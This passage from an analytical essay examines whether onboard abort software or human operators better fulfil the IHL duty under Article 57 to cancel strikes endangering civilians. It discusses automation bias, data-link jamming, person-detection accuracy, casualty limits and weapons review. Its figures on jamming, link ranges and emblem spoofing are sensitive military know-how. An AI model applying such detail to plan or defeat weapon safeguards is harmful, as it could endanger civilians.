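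Sharing the task with a computer may make the person less careful. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of looking for oneself.

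On those figures, giving a missile an onboard abort as well as an operator could let more dangerous strikes through. If the computer fails to stop 20 per cent of dangerous strikes and the operator misses 41 per cent of those, together they miss 8.2 per cent, while an operator with no computer misses 3 per cent. The pair do worse than the operator alone whenever the computer fails to stop more than about 7 per cent. The true figures would differ, because aircrews have more training than students and a real strike is harder to read than a gauge. But an air force cannot assume that adding a computer to a competent operator always helps.

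The number of missiles each operator supervises also matters. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation where each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Their performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. This is the closest of these experiments to the task at issue, but noticing a family in a doorway probably demands closer attention to each picture than choosing a new target does, so the workable number may be well below 16.

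Reaction times also vary widely when a machine has been in control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers facing a hazard would respond faster, and so would a missile operator. Still, planners who rely on the average will overlook the slow responses, which can come too late to prevent deaths when the flight lasts only 30 seconds.

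Boredom also becomes a problem when a cruise missile flies for 100 minutes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps with an occasional double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. An operator who starts watching just before impact avoids this decline, but has less time to learn what normal activity around the target looks like.

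### The data link

A remote operator depends on a data link to receive images and send commands. When a drone fires a Hellfire, the vulnerable link is usually the one between the drone and its crew, because the missile itself only follows the laser. For a cruise missile, the link has to reach the missile itself.

Distance alone causes some delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 km up, so a picture relayed through it takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the operator, and the command takes as long to return. Processing the video adds more delay. Close to impact, even half a second noticeably reduces how far a missile can still divert.

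A low-flying missile can also drop below the horizon. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres at which two radio antennas can reach each other directly is roughly

d = 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. A missile at 50 m can reach a 10 m mast up to about 42 km away, and an aircraft at 10,000 m up to about 440 km away. Hills and buildings shorten both distances. Air forces can use a relay aircraft or a satellite instead, but then the override depends on that being available at the right moment.

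Jamming gets worse as the missile approaches the target. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so at the missile's receiver the ratio of jamming to signal is

J/S = (P_J/P_S) × (D_S/D_J)²

Here P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, and D_J and D_S are their distances from the missile. If the two are equally powerful, with the transmitter 50 km away and the jammer 1 km away, the jamming is 2,500 times stronger than the friendly signal. Engineers can offset much of this difference with antennas that favour signals from behind and radios that keep changing frequency. But defenders tend to put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link is most likely to fail in the last seconds, when civilians who arrived late would come into view. A wire or optical fibre avoids radio jamming, but it reduces range and can break.

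An enemy can try to hack the link that lets an attacker steer a missile. In another part of its case study, CCDCOE imagines that one state fires at a military objective and the other hacks into the guidance system. Both struggle for control until the missile crashes in a neighbourhood of the defending state with no sign of a military objective. An independent investigation cannot establish who held control at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash. The case is invented, and seizing control of an encrypted link would be much harder than jamming it. Still, with human override the attacker may be unable to prove who steered the missile, a problem Storm Shadow avoids by having no command link.

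### Override on paper and in practice

A weapon has nominal override if a person has some means of stopping or redirecting it. The override is effective only if that person would probably notice the problem, understand it and act in time. A US delegation drew a similar distinction when it warned that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The delegation was talking about starting attacks, but an operator can just as easily let one continue by reflex.

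The gap between the two is easy to underestimate, because several fairly reliable steps can make an unreliable whole. Suppose the link works 95 per cent of the time, the operator notices arriving civilians 80 per cent of the time, and having noticed them, judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the operator needs eight seconds of a 30-second flight, so that 22/30 of arrivals come early enough. If these chances are independent, the probability of a successful diversion is

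0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 22/30 ≈ 0.50

If the operator has to ask a commander and needs 18 seconds, it falls to about 0.27, although both operators nominally have the same power to divert the missile.

This is one reason not to rely on override alone. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) places human supervision and intervention alongside limits on the weapon's targets, area and time of operation, and measures to keep civilians out of that area. The paper is about autonomous weapons, but such limits help with other missiles too. If a railway bridge is attacked at night, when no trains run, avoiding civilian harm depends less on how quickly an operator can react.

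An onboard abort that stopped 60 per cent of strikes endangering late arrivals would outperform the first of these operators. Its designers would have to demonstrate that figure in streets like those where the missile will be used, with people partly hidden by cars and doorways. The comparison covers only dangers that a seeker can detect, not news that reaches headquarters during the flight.

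## Which legal judgements a computer can make in flight

A seeker measures heat, light or radar echoes, but Article 57(2)(b) is about whether a target is military, whether it has special protection and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Before a computer can abort an attack on any of these grounds, engineers and planners have to find a measurable proxy for it, which is fairly easy for a warship and very hard for a school.

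### Military by nature or by use

The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships, from those that become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A warship normally stays military throughout a missile's flight, and its shape and radar signature differ from those of a merchant ship. If the seeker finds a ferry where planners expected a frigate, the computer can abort on grounds close to the legal ones. The match isn't perfect, because a frigate whose crew has just surrendered may have the same radar signature as one still fighting.

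Use is much harder to measure. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, and the vehicle is a military objective only while it does so. The next day it may carry families away from the front, and its shape and engine heat will be the same. Planners could add clues such as the direction of travel or the presence of armoured vehicles, but fleeing families also travel in convoys, often on the same roads as soldiers.

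A seeker has even less to measure when the target is a building. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 165 schoolgirls. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, internal US investigations suggest that outdated data led the people choosing targets to mistake the school for a military base. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI, though not necessarily the source of the faulty intelligence, carried it into operations very quickly and left fewer chances to verify it.

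An onboard check like Storm Shadow's would probably not have saved the school, because the building would have matched the missile's stored picture. Software that detects people might not have helped either, since planners who believe they are attacking a base expect people to be there.

A sensor that can detect a person may also be unable to tell whether that person is a civilian. In a coarse infrared image, a staff officer smoking outside the headquarters looks much like a visitor. A designer could make the missile abort whenever it detects anyone, but a busy headquarters would then be almost impossible to attack. Alternatively, the missile could try to distinguish people by their weapons, clothing or movements. The ICRC points out that this could easily go wrong, because a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce sensor readings similar to those of one who is about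 to shoulder a weapon and fire.

Bruun and colleagues report that participants at the SIPRI workshop listed several judgements that arguably cannot be turned into technical indicators, including whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, whether a fighter is out of action, and whether an attack must be cancelled or suspended. States disagree about whether the obstacle is the law itself or only today's technology. Better sensors and software will remove part of a technological obstacle, but if the obstacle is the law, even a perfectly accurate computer may not be enough.

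### Signs of special protection

Special protection seems easiest to automate, because hospitals and ambulances can carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, but only if the missile's camera can detect the emblem. Storm Shadow's seeker measures heat, and ordinary red and white paint at the same temperature look almost alike in a thermal image. The emblem would need materials that stand out in infrared.

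If the emblem does stand out, its size helps a great deal. With a camera in which each pixel covers 0.2 thousandths of a radian, a roof emblem 5 m across is ten pixels wide at 2.5 km, which may be enough to recognise a cross. A missile flying at 270 m/s then has about nine seconds left and could move more than 800 m to the side at the sideways acceleration assumed earlier. In a shallow dive, however, the camera views the roof at a slant, and at a dive angle of 30 degrees the emblem is only five pixels high.

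Just Security's April 2026 article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors. It adds that protective emblems seem to be missing from the training data, or that developers treat them as background. Aid workers can also resemble soldiers, since they drive in convoys, use armoured vehicles and work from guarded compounds. Many display their own organisation's logo instead of a Geneva Conventions emblem, as the World Central Kitchen convoy did when Israeli forces struck it in April 2024. Software trained only on the official emblems would miss these workers. The article is about software that helps choose targets, but a missile's seeker would face the same problem with less time and a poorer image.

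In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose that hospitals transmit a radio signal, which could avoid the problem of reading a painted sign. In their scheme, the weapon detects a radar beacon, works out the beacon's position and checks a database for a protected site there. It then signals an electronic tag on the building and steers away when the tag replies.

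The last step would be difficult for a fast missile. Hinck and colleagues say active tags have a range of a few metres to several kilometres, depending on the surroundings. If the range were 300 m, a missile flying at 270 m/s would have 1.1 seconds left after detecting the tag, enough to shift its path by about 12 m. It would have to turn away either as soon as it detected the tag or after checking the database. An onboard copy of the database would avoid the need for a data link, but it could be out of date.

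An enemy could also misuse the signs. Painting a cross on an ammunition store could divert every missile with this software to its crash point. Hinck and colleagues suggest encrypting and authenticating the radio signal. This would make forgery harder, but an enemy could still put a genuine transmitter in the wrong place. A hospital may also keep its emblem after losing its protection because of how the enemy uses it, and a hospital without an emblem may still be protected. The computer can therefore check for a sign, but planners have to decide what to do when the sign conflicts with their intelligence.

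### A harm limit fixed before launch

For proportionality, some military lawyers propose a casualty limit of the kind described earlier. A commander sets it before launch to reflect the target's value, and the computer only compares it with the expected harm. Allowing for people the seeker cannot detect, the missile aborts if

H₀ + Hₛ > L

Here H₀ is the number of casualties planners expect among people the seeker cannot detect, who are mostly indoors. Hₛ is the number expected among civilians the seeker does detect, and L is the commander's limit.

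Suppose planners expect three civilian casualties inside the headquarters and the commander sets a limit of five. If the seeker detects civilians outside and one more casualty is likely, the total is four and the missile continues. If three more are likely, the total is six and the missile aborts.

The sum of H₀ and Hₛ can be wrong because it counts anyone who has just walked out of the building twice and omits people the software fails to detect. If tests show that the software finds only half of the people in the open, planners should divide Hₛ by 0.5. An estimate of 1.5 casualties outside then becomes three, and the total rises from 4.5 to six. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to critical infrastructure. Cameras can't measure this harm, so planners have to include it in H₀ before launch.

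The main objection concerns L, because the military advantage from destroying a headquarters may be large at the start of an offensive and small once the enemy army has collapsed. The ICRC holds that changes in the wider military situation affect how much advantage an attacker may reasonably anticipate. Some participants in the SIPRI workshop also noted that anyone who programs such a rule must be willing to put numbers on the values involved.

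Defenders of preset limits can reply that crews rarely weigh these things afresh either. In American practice, an estimate of collateral damage helps determine how senior the approving commander must be, and for planned strikes that commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The pilot or drone operator then works within the approval. Sassòli and Quintin do not expect a pilot to repeat the whole assessment (see the section on the duty to cancel). According to Bruun and colleagues, a handful of states and experts go further and see no general legal obstacle to weapons that compute elements relevant to civilian loss and military advantage.

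The reply is convincing for a 30-second flight towards a target whose value is unlikely to change. It is weaker for a cruise missile that flies for 100 minutes, because headquarters can tell an operator that the general has left, and the operator can then stop a strike that is still within the limit. Without a link, planners can at best program the limit to fall during the flight. For example, they might lower L from five to three after 20 minutes, so that detecting anyone outside would then trigger an abort.

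They can also avoid most of the argument about value by setting L equal to H₀ from the start. The missile then aborts whenever the seeker detects a civilian in danger whom the planners had not counted. The computer has to detect people and recognise them as civilians, but it does not have to compare lives with military advantage. However, the missile will abandon some strikes that the law would have allowed, because one passer-by at slight risk does not usually make an attack on an important headquarters disproportionate.

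### How well software detects people and vehicles

Public tests rarely use missile seekers, so the evidence comes mostly from drones, ground cameras and collections of photographs. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most useful recent tests. It evaluated eight families of publicly available detection software on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames contained 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. Nobody outside the project had access to the footage, so none of the software could have been trained on it.

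The best program had an average precision of close to 30 per cent, both from the air and from the ground. Average precision combines how many of the real objects the software finds with how many of its detections are correct, across all confidence thresholds. The score is far below the 100 per cent of a perfect detector, though it does not mean that the software found 30 per cent of the people. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the results from the air, but every program still had difficulty detecting small objects there, and a person seen from an approaching missile is a small object until the last few seconds.

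This test probably understates what a missile manufacturer could achieve. The programs had no training on military footage, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. A manufacturer could use thousands of images from its own seeker. The computer also gets many frames during an approach, and often needs to find only one member of a group. If it has a chance p of detecting each person, and the chances are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of n people is

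1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the computer's chance of detecting each person, p, is 0.3 and the detections are independent, it would detect at least one person in a group of ten 97 per cent of the time, but would miss a child alone 70 per cent of the time. Detections are seldom independent, though. If ten people are standing under the same awning, the computer may well miss all of them.

Infrared detection software scores much better on easier images. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), a review of methods for finding small objects in infrared images, reports that most of the recent methods detect more than 95 per cent of the objects in small datasets with few types of scene, with a false alarm rate below 15 pixels per million. On a camera with 640 by 512 pixels, that is up to five false pixels in every frame. A designer can remove most random errors by requiring a warm spot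 to appear in several successive frames, but this does not filter out a dog or a warm chimney, which will appear in all of them. The main task for future research, according to the review, is to develop software that works in any type of scene.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply when the scene changes. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested how well a general-purpose image model could sort 289 pictures of military vehicles, taken from three videos of the war in Ukraine, into types such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. Alblas and colleagues attribute the differences to video quality. They had already cut the vehicles out of the frames, so the model did not have to find them. The model had no special training for the task, and the study was about ways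 of diagnosing errors rather than building the best classifier. Even so, a planner who had seen only the results from the first two videos would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on the third.

Smoke and bad weather also degrade such software, and developers often test without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of cameras that detect drones in the sky, notes that most such systems are developed and evaluated in clear air. For drone images of the ground, it cites HazyDet, a collection of 383,000 labelled objects in real and simulated haze. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues extended their work to thermal and night-time images in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) because an existing set of military drone images did not cover enough real conditions.

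In the ground-level photographs used for *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), nets and branches generally left vehicles visible but hid the details that distinguish one type from another. Camouflage could therefore easily trigger an abort in a missile that must recognise a particular type of launcher to continue. It might have less effect on a missile that aborts when it detects any vehicle near a building, though nets may hide more from above than from the ground.

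Combat experience in Ukraine is more encouraging about range. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that onboard recognition used to work at 300 m and now works at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in optimal conditions. It also credits the software with countering decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. These ranges are for military equipment. A person is much smaller, so a missile with the same camera would have to be closer to recognise one, with only a few seconds left before impact.

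False aborts, or failures like them, also occur in combat. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then turned away at the last minute. The institute links this to reported glitches in the drone's automatic lock-on. The turn was not meant to protect anyone, but the failure would look the same in a missile with an abort function.

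### Missed and false aborts in 1,000 launches

In an example with invented figures, an air force launches 1,000 missiles at lawful targets. In 20 cases, civilians arrive during the flight and make the strike unlawful, while the other 980 strikes remain lawful. The missiles' computers detect the danger in 90 per cent of the unlawful cases and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the lawful ones, so they stop 18 unlawful strikes and 49 lawful ones.

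A human operator with a working link notices the civilians half the time and wrongly aborts 1 per cent of lawful strikes. The link works in 80 per cent of flights. The operator therefore stops 8 of the 20 unlawful strikes (20 × 0.8 × 0.5) and about 8 lawful ones.

| Who can abort | Unlawful strikes stopped (of 20) | Missed aborts | False aborts (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 8 | 12 | 8 |
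| Computer only | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Either, with independent errors | 18.8 | 1.2 | 56 |
| Either, with a shared camera | about 18.2 | about 1.8 | 49 to 56 |

If the operator and the computer make mistakes independently, the operator catches 40 per cent of the dangerous cases that the computer misses, or 0.8 of the remaining two. Independence is plausible if the operator is watching a drone's video from another angle. If the operator has only the picture from the missile's seeker, then whatever hid the civilians from the computer, such as smoke or a parked lorry, will often hide them from the operator as well. Suppose the operator notices only one in ten of the groups of civilians that the computer missed. The operator then catches only 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 of the two dangerous cases. Adding a second camera would therefore help more than having an operator check the same image.

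Of the 67 missiles the computer diverts, only 18, or 27 per cent, were heading for an unlawful strike. The loss from diverting the other 49 is mostly military, but every diversion also endangers people near the crash point. If each unlawful strike would have killed three civilians and each diversion kills 0.1 people on average, the 67 diversions save 54 lives and kill 6.7 people, which is clearly a worthwhile exchange.

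Diversion saves few lives on balance when late arrivals are rare. With two dangerous cases in 1,000 launches instead of 20, the computer saves 5.4 lives, but its roughly 52 diversions kill 5.2 people. The software performs no worse than before, but nearly all its alarms are now false. For remote targets, planners would need a very safe crash point or a stricter threshold for diverting.

An air force might reduce false aborts by letting the operator overrule the computer. Suppose the missile aborts after an alarm unless the operator cancels the abort, the link works 80% of the time, and the operator judges nine alarms in ten correctly when it does. The system then stops 18 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 16.6 unlawful strikes and 49 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 13.7 lawful ones. Compared with aborting after every alarm, it loses 1.4 correct aborts and avoids about 35 false ones. But the operator needs several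 seconds to check each alarm, and there may not be enough time with a heavy missile.

The assumption that operators judge alarms well also needs testing. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments they ran in 2024, with and without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference to participants' choices in fairly simple scenes, where they trusted their own eyes. This gives some reassurance that people don't simply follow the machine, but an alarm is most useful in a difficult scene.

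### Testing and legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires a legal review of autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that a reviewer must be satisfied that an autonomous weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use, and must be able to understand, predict and explain how it works. It makes sense to review a missile in the same way if planners intend to rely on its abort function.

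A reviewer would first ask how the air force intends to use the missile. If the missile will attack headquarters in cities, tests in an empty desert show little about how often it would fail to abort when civilians are present. The testers need streets with people in doorways, behind cars and under trees, by day, at night and in smoke. They can carry the seeker on an aircraft and run the software without firing anything. They should also repeat the approaches with no civilians present, because a computer that always aborts would pass every test with civilians in view.

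The number of tests needed grows quickly with the detection rate that testers want to show. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the computer detects at least 90 per cent of dangerous cases, they need 29 trials without a miss, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If they allow one miss, they need 46. To show a detection rate of 99 per cent, they need 299 trials without a miss. By the same kind of calculation, Brimstone's 21 hits in 22 trials are compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 80 per cent.

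Those numbers apply to one set of conditions. Four kinds of weather, day and night, and five kinds of street make 40 combinations, which would require 1,160 error-free trials at 29 per combination. Alblas and colleagues warn that nobody can test every possible image. They are developing software that groups a classifier's mistakes by what the images have in common, which could show testers which conditions need more trials. Their results do not yet justify leaving that work entirely to software.

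A poor result would not necessarily make the missile unlawful. Many lawful missiles have no abort function, so the reviewer could approve the missile but forbid planners to rely on the function in cities. Planners would then have to consider again, each time they choose weapons for an attack under Article 57, whether the function is good enough to replace an operator.

States have not agreed on how much error is tolerable in an autonomous weapon. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make such a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no consensus. Bo points out that a standard requiring the computer to do at least as well as a person lacks a baseline, because there are no statistics on human targeting errors in a field where secrecy is common. Bo also objects to the comparison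 itself, because people and software increasingly make targeting decisions together, and because recognising an object is not the same as judging whether an attack is lawful.

Testers could show trained operators the same recorded approaches that they give the software, with realistic delays and link failures, and count both kinds of error. They could then test the operator and the software together. These tests would replace the invented figures above with real ones, but they would not settle whether recognition amounts to legal judgement.

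A single reliability score would still mislead. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that reliability depends on the task, the place and the user, giving the example of a rifle that works in a laboratory and jams in a sandy desert. Its example closer to this case is a missile that homes on radar signals and reliably flies to the strongest one. If a crew fires it where civilian transmitters are operating, the mistake is the crew's. An abort function that detects 95 per cent of people in the open might be good enough for an isolated bridge and useless for an apartment block, where nearly everyone is indoors.

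Just Security proposes a narrower pass-or-fail test of whether targeting algorithms refrain from recommending strikes when a protective emblem is present. This is easier to agree on than a general error rate, because there is seldom a good reason to miss a clearly visible red cross. Someone still has to decide how large and clean the emblem must be, at what distance the software must recognise it, and how many errors the software can make before it fails the test.

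Software updates complicate any approval. CSIS reports that recognition models in Ukraine need continuous battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy changes its methods. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects. An air force that retrains its abort software every month would therefore need frequent reviews, supported by a fixed set of tests that it runs on every new version before loading it into a missile.

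## Whether the law requires a human to decide

Suppose tests show that, when deciding from the same pictures whether to abort, a missile's computer misses no more dangerous cases and raises no more false alarms than a trained operator. An air force could then do without the operator and the data link and put no more civilians at risk. The legality of doing so depends on whether the law governs only what happens to civilians or also who decides.

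States and lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a human to decide. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), describes the range of opinion. Some hold that only people can carry out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, so people must make the judgements involved. Others think the law mainly aims to prevent unlawful harm, and that it matters little whether a person or a machine prevents it. A middle position is that people keep these duties but may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where this makes unlawful harm less likely.

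### What Article 57 leaves unsaid

Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) uses the passive voice and does not specify who must cancel an attack. One could argue that if the drafters had wanted a person to cancel it, they would have written so, as they did in Article 57(2)(a).

The drafting history suggests a simpler explanation for why Article 57(2)(b) does not say who must cancel or suspend an attack. In the conference records that Jensen cites, Switzerland, Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden worried about the burden on junior soldiers, so the debate was about rank. The open wording also covers pilots and gunners who had no part in planning the attack, but it does not show that anyone had a computer in mind.

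The wording still matters because "shall be cancelled" describes a result, which a machine can bring about as well as a person can. But the duty to cancel is conditional, and checking the condition may require judging whether the expected harm is excessive. A machine could do this only if a person had already decided how much harm is excessive.

### The case for judging only the result

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify who must perform it. Machines may one day do that analysis as well as people, or better, and Jensen would hold them to the "best application possible" of the law instead of the best that is humanly possible. If a computer aborts attacks as well as an operator does, Jensen sees no legal reason to prefer the operator.

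Jensen also notes that states have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, without agreeing that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. Their lack of agreement shows that they have not accepted a separate rule on human control, but it does not settle what Article 57 already means. Jensen acknowledges that Greece and Germany think existing law does require some human control.

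*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice found no rule that makes the legality of a weapon depend on specific authorisation. This supports Jensen's view that a state may own a missile with an onboard abort and no link, since it suggests that anyone who objects must point to a prohibition. It is less useful for deciding whether the state has met its duty to take precautions, a duty that nobody disputes.

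The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, regards the human-centred reading as merely a product of the law's history. The proportionality rule developed around the standard of a "reasonable military commander", but Kurosaki sees no necessary connection between the two and thinks lawyers could adapt the standard to machines. But all law is a product of history, and a rule remains binding until states change it or come to interpret it differently. Kurosaki's call for lawyers to explore an alternative approach is more a proposal than an account of what Article 57 means now. Kurosaki also argues that armies can expose machines to dangers that the law could not require soldiers to accept, though this has little bearing on missiles, which are destroyed in use anyway.

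The American position is more directly useful to an air force. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that existing treaties are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, not to increase human control as such. Human control can help achieve these aims, but Ney said it should not be "an end in itself".

Even if Ney is right, an air force may still need the operator. If human control is a means of protecting civilians, planners have to consider what it would add to their other means. An operator with a different view of the target would catch some dangers that an equally accurate computer misses. To give up that protection, the air force would need a reason beyond equal accuracy, such as jamming, the loss of scarce missiles or too many false aborts.

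### The case for human judgement

In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that they cannot delegate that judgment to machine processes. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities that can comply with the law only through what people decide and do. Some rules, including parts of Article 57, also expressly address those people.

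This shows that people are responsible for complying with the law, but not that a person must make each judgement when it is needed. A hotel also acts only through people, yet its sprinklers can start without anyone's approval. The ICRC partly accepts this point, agreeing that machines may perform technical tasks if a person judges whether those tasks are enough for the attack to comply with the law. Counting the people near a door is plausibly a technical task, but deciding how many deaths would be excessive is not.

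A better argument for human judgement is that someone must be able to give reasons for a strike. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that the law's terms may be vague by design, so that commanders defending a decision later can appeal to their experience and judgement. Suppose a missile aborts when its software reports at least 80 per cent confidence that civilians are present, and it strikes a street where the reported confidence was 70 per cent. The software provides no reason for the strike beyond these numbers. The planners may have had good reasons for choosing 80 per cent as a policy for many flights, but those reasons may not justify the strike on this particular street.

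The assumption that the computer is as accurate as a person is also hard to verify, because testers can compare the two only on dangers they have thought of, such as buses, passers-by and red crosses. Article 57(2)(b) applies to anything that makes it apparent that the attack would be unlawful. If the staff of the headquarters hung white sheets from every window to surrender, an operator would probably understand, or at least hesitate. Software trained to detect people and vehicles would have no reason to abort, even if its test scores were identical to the operator's. This supports keeping a person involved, but only because of what people can do that the software cannot. The objection would be much weaker if the missile carried a more general AI model that could interpret unfamiliar scenes.

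### Built-in features and the choice of weapon

Designers can build some precautions into the weapon. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the United States and France have suggested features such as fail-safes and self-destruct mechanisms. Other states reply that a programmed mechanism cannot replace the evaluation that Article 57 requires of those who plan or decide upon an attack.

The ICRC's view is that autonomous diversion does not by itself fulfil the duty of precaution. Under that view, planners can still count the feature in a missile's favour. But if another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the ICRC says the attacker may have to choose it. The same may apply if the choice is between two autonomous weapons and a person can quickly deactivate only one of them.

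This argument about choosing weapons depends on how much civilian harm each would cause, unlike the ICRC's claim that people cannot delegate legal judgements. Suppose an air force has one type of missile with an operator and no abort software, and another with abort software and no operator. If both would cause the same civilian harm, the duty to minimise that harm gives no reason to prefer the missile with an operator. In practice the expected harm will seldom be equal, since an operator can act on news from headquarters, while the software reacts faster and needs no communications link. If the air force also has a missile with both an operator and abort software, planners need a reason to choose one of the other two instead.

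### An advance decision or a new one

According to the ICRC, people who activate an autonomous weapon must judge at that moment whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, because nobody will select the individual targets later. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike. On this view, a commander who launches a missile with an onboard abort approves a conditional order. For example, the missile is to destroy a headquarters unless its seeker detects more than two civilians within 30 metres, in which case it is to fly to a disused quarry. The commander has already decided whether the strike should continue for any given number of civilians, and the computer only counts them.

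On this account, an onboard abort is the commander's own decision, made in advance. That is convincing as long as people have settled how the missile should respond to everything the computer might report, but not if they have left a judgment to the software, such as estimating during the flight how much military advantage the strike still offers.

Planners could test the software before launch by writing down what the missile should do, and why, for a range of seeker images. If its outputs match their answers, an abort carries out their decision. If they can find out what the missile will do only by running the software, they have left much of the decision to it. They do not have to predict exactly when the software will recognise a person, just as a commander cannot predict exactly when a lookout will.

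The requirement to judge every possible strike must still allow commanders to accept some risk of error. Suppose one strike in 50 becomes unlawful during the flight because of the danger to civilians, and the computer fails to abort one in ten of those strikes. One launch in 500 then ends in a missed abort. If each missed abort kills 20 people, the expected number of deaths from missed aborts is 0.04 per launch. Few commanders would call that excessive for an important headquarters. If the possibility of a missed abort made the launch unlawful, nobody could ever lawfully fire the missile. Nor could anyone lawfully fire an otherwise identical missile without an abort function, since it would hit civilians in these circumstances ten times as often. The ICRC presumably does not intend this, but its wording does not specify how much risk a commander may accept.

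Treating the abort as an advance decision is also a problem, because the ICRC says that advance instructions are not sufficient on their own when the duty to cancel continues during the attack. If the abort is instead a new decision, it is made during the attack, but by a machine. Jensen avoids this difficulty by accepting that a weapon may cancel an attack based on evidence it has gathered. Anyone who shares the ICRC's premises has to explain when an advance decision is sufficient.

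### The pilot who never sees the target

The last person in the targeting chain may exercise little legal judgement. Merel Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 pilot who attacks in weather too poor to see the target. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer reviews the target before the mission, and the pilot trusts the chain of command to have checked that the attack is lawful.

Ekelhof concludes that control over targeting is spread across many people, and that an analysis of human control should recognise this. Britain took a similar view in a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes. It said that control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards over a weapon's life, and that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable.

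If the pilot's attack in Ekelhof's example is lawful, the law cannot require the last person to act before impact to repeat the whole legal assessment. This supports relying on planners for much of the judgement in a Storm Shadow strike. But the example does not show that an attack can be lawful without human judgement, because a lawyer and others in the targeting cell had already considered that particular target.

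The pilot can also receive new information. If civilians enter the building before the weapon is released, a controller can call off the attack by radio. Jensen quotes a similar point from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a set of rules that legal experts drew up for cyber operations. Under the manual, even people who did not plan or decide upon a cyber attack must take appropriate steps if they learn that its target may be protected. A missile with an onboard abort and no communications link can respond only to what its own sensors detect.

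This advantage is gone once the pilot releases a bomb that nobody can redirect. The important factor is then the age of the last human judgement at impact, which may be half a minute for a bomb, 15 minutes for a Storm Shadow and 100 minutes for some Tomahawks. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report a common assumption that the assessment must be closer in time to the use of force when the surroundings are less predictable and civilians are more likely to be present. By that standard, a 15-minute-old judgement might be recent enough for a strike on a radar on an uninhabited island but far too old for a strike on a headquarters on a market street.

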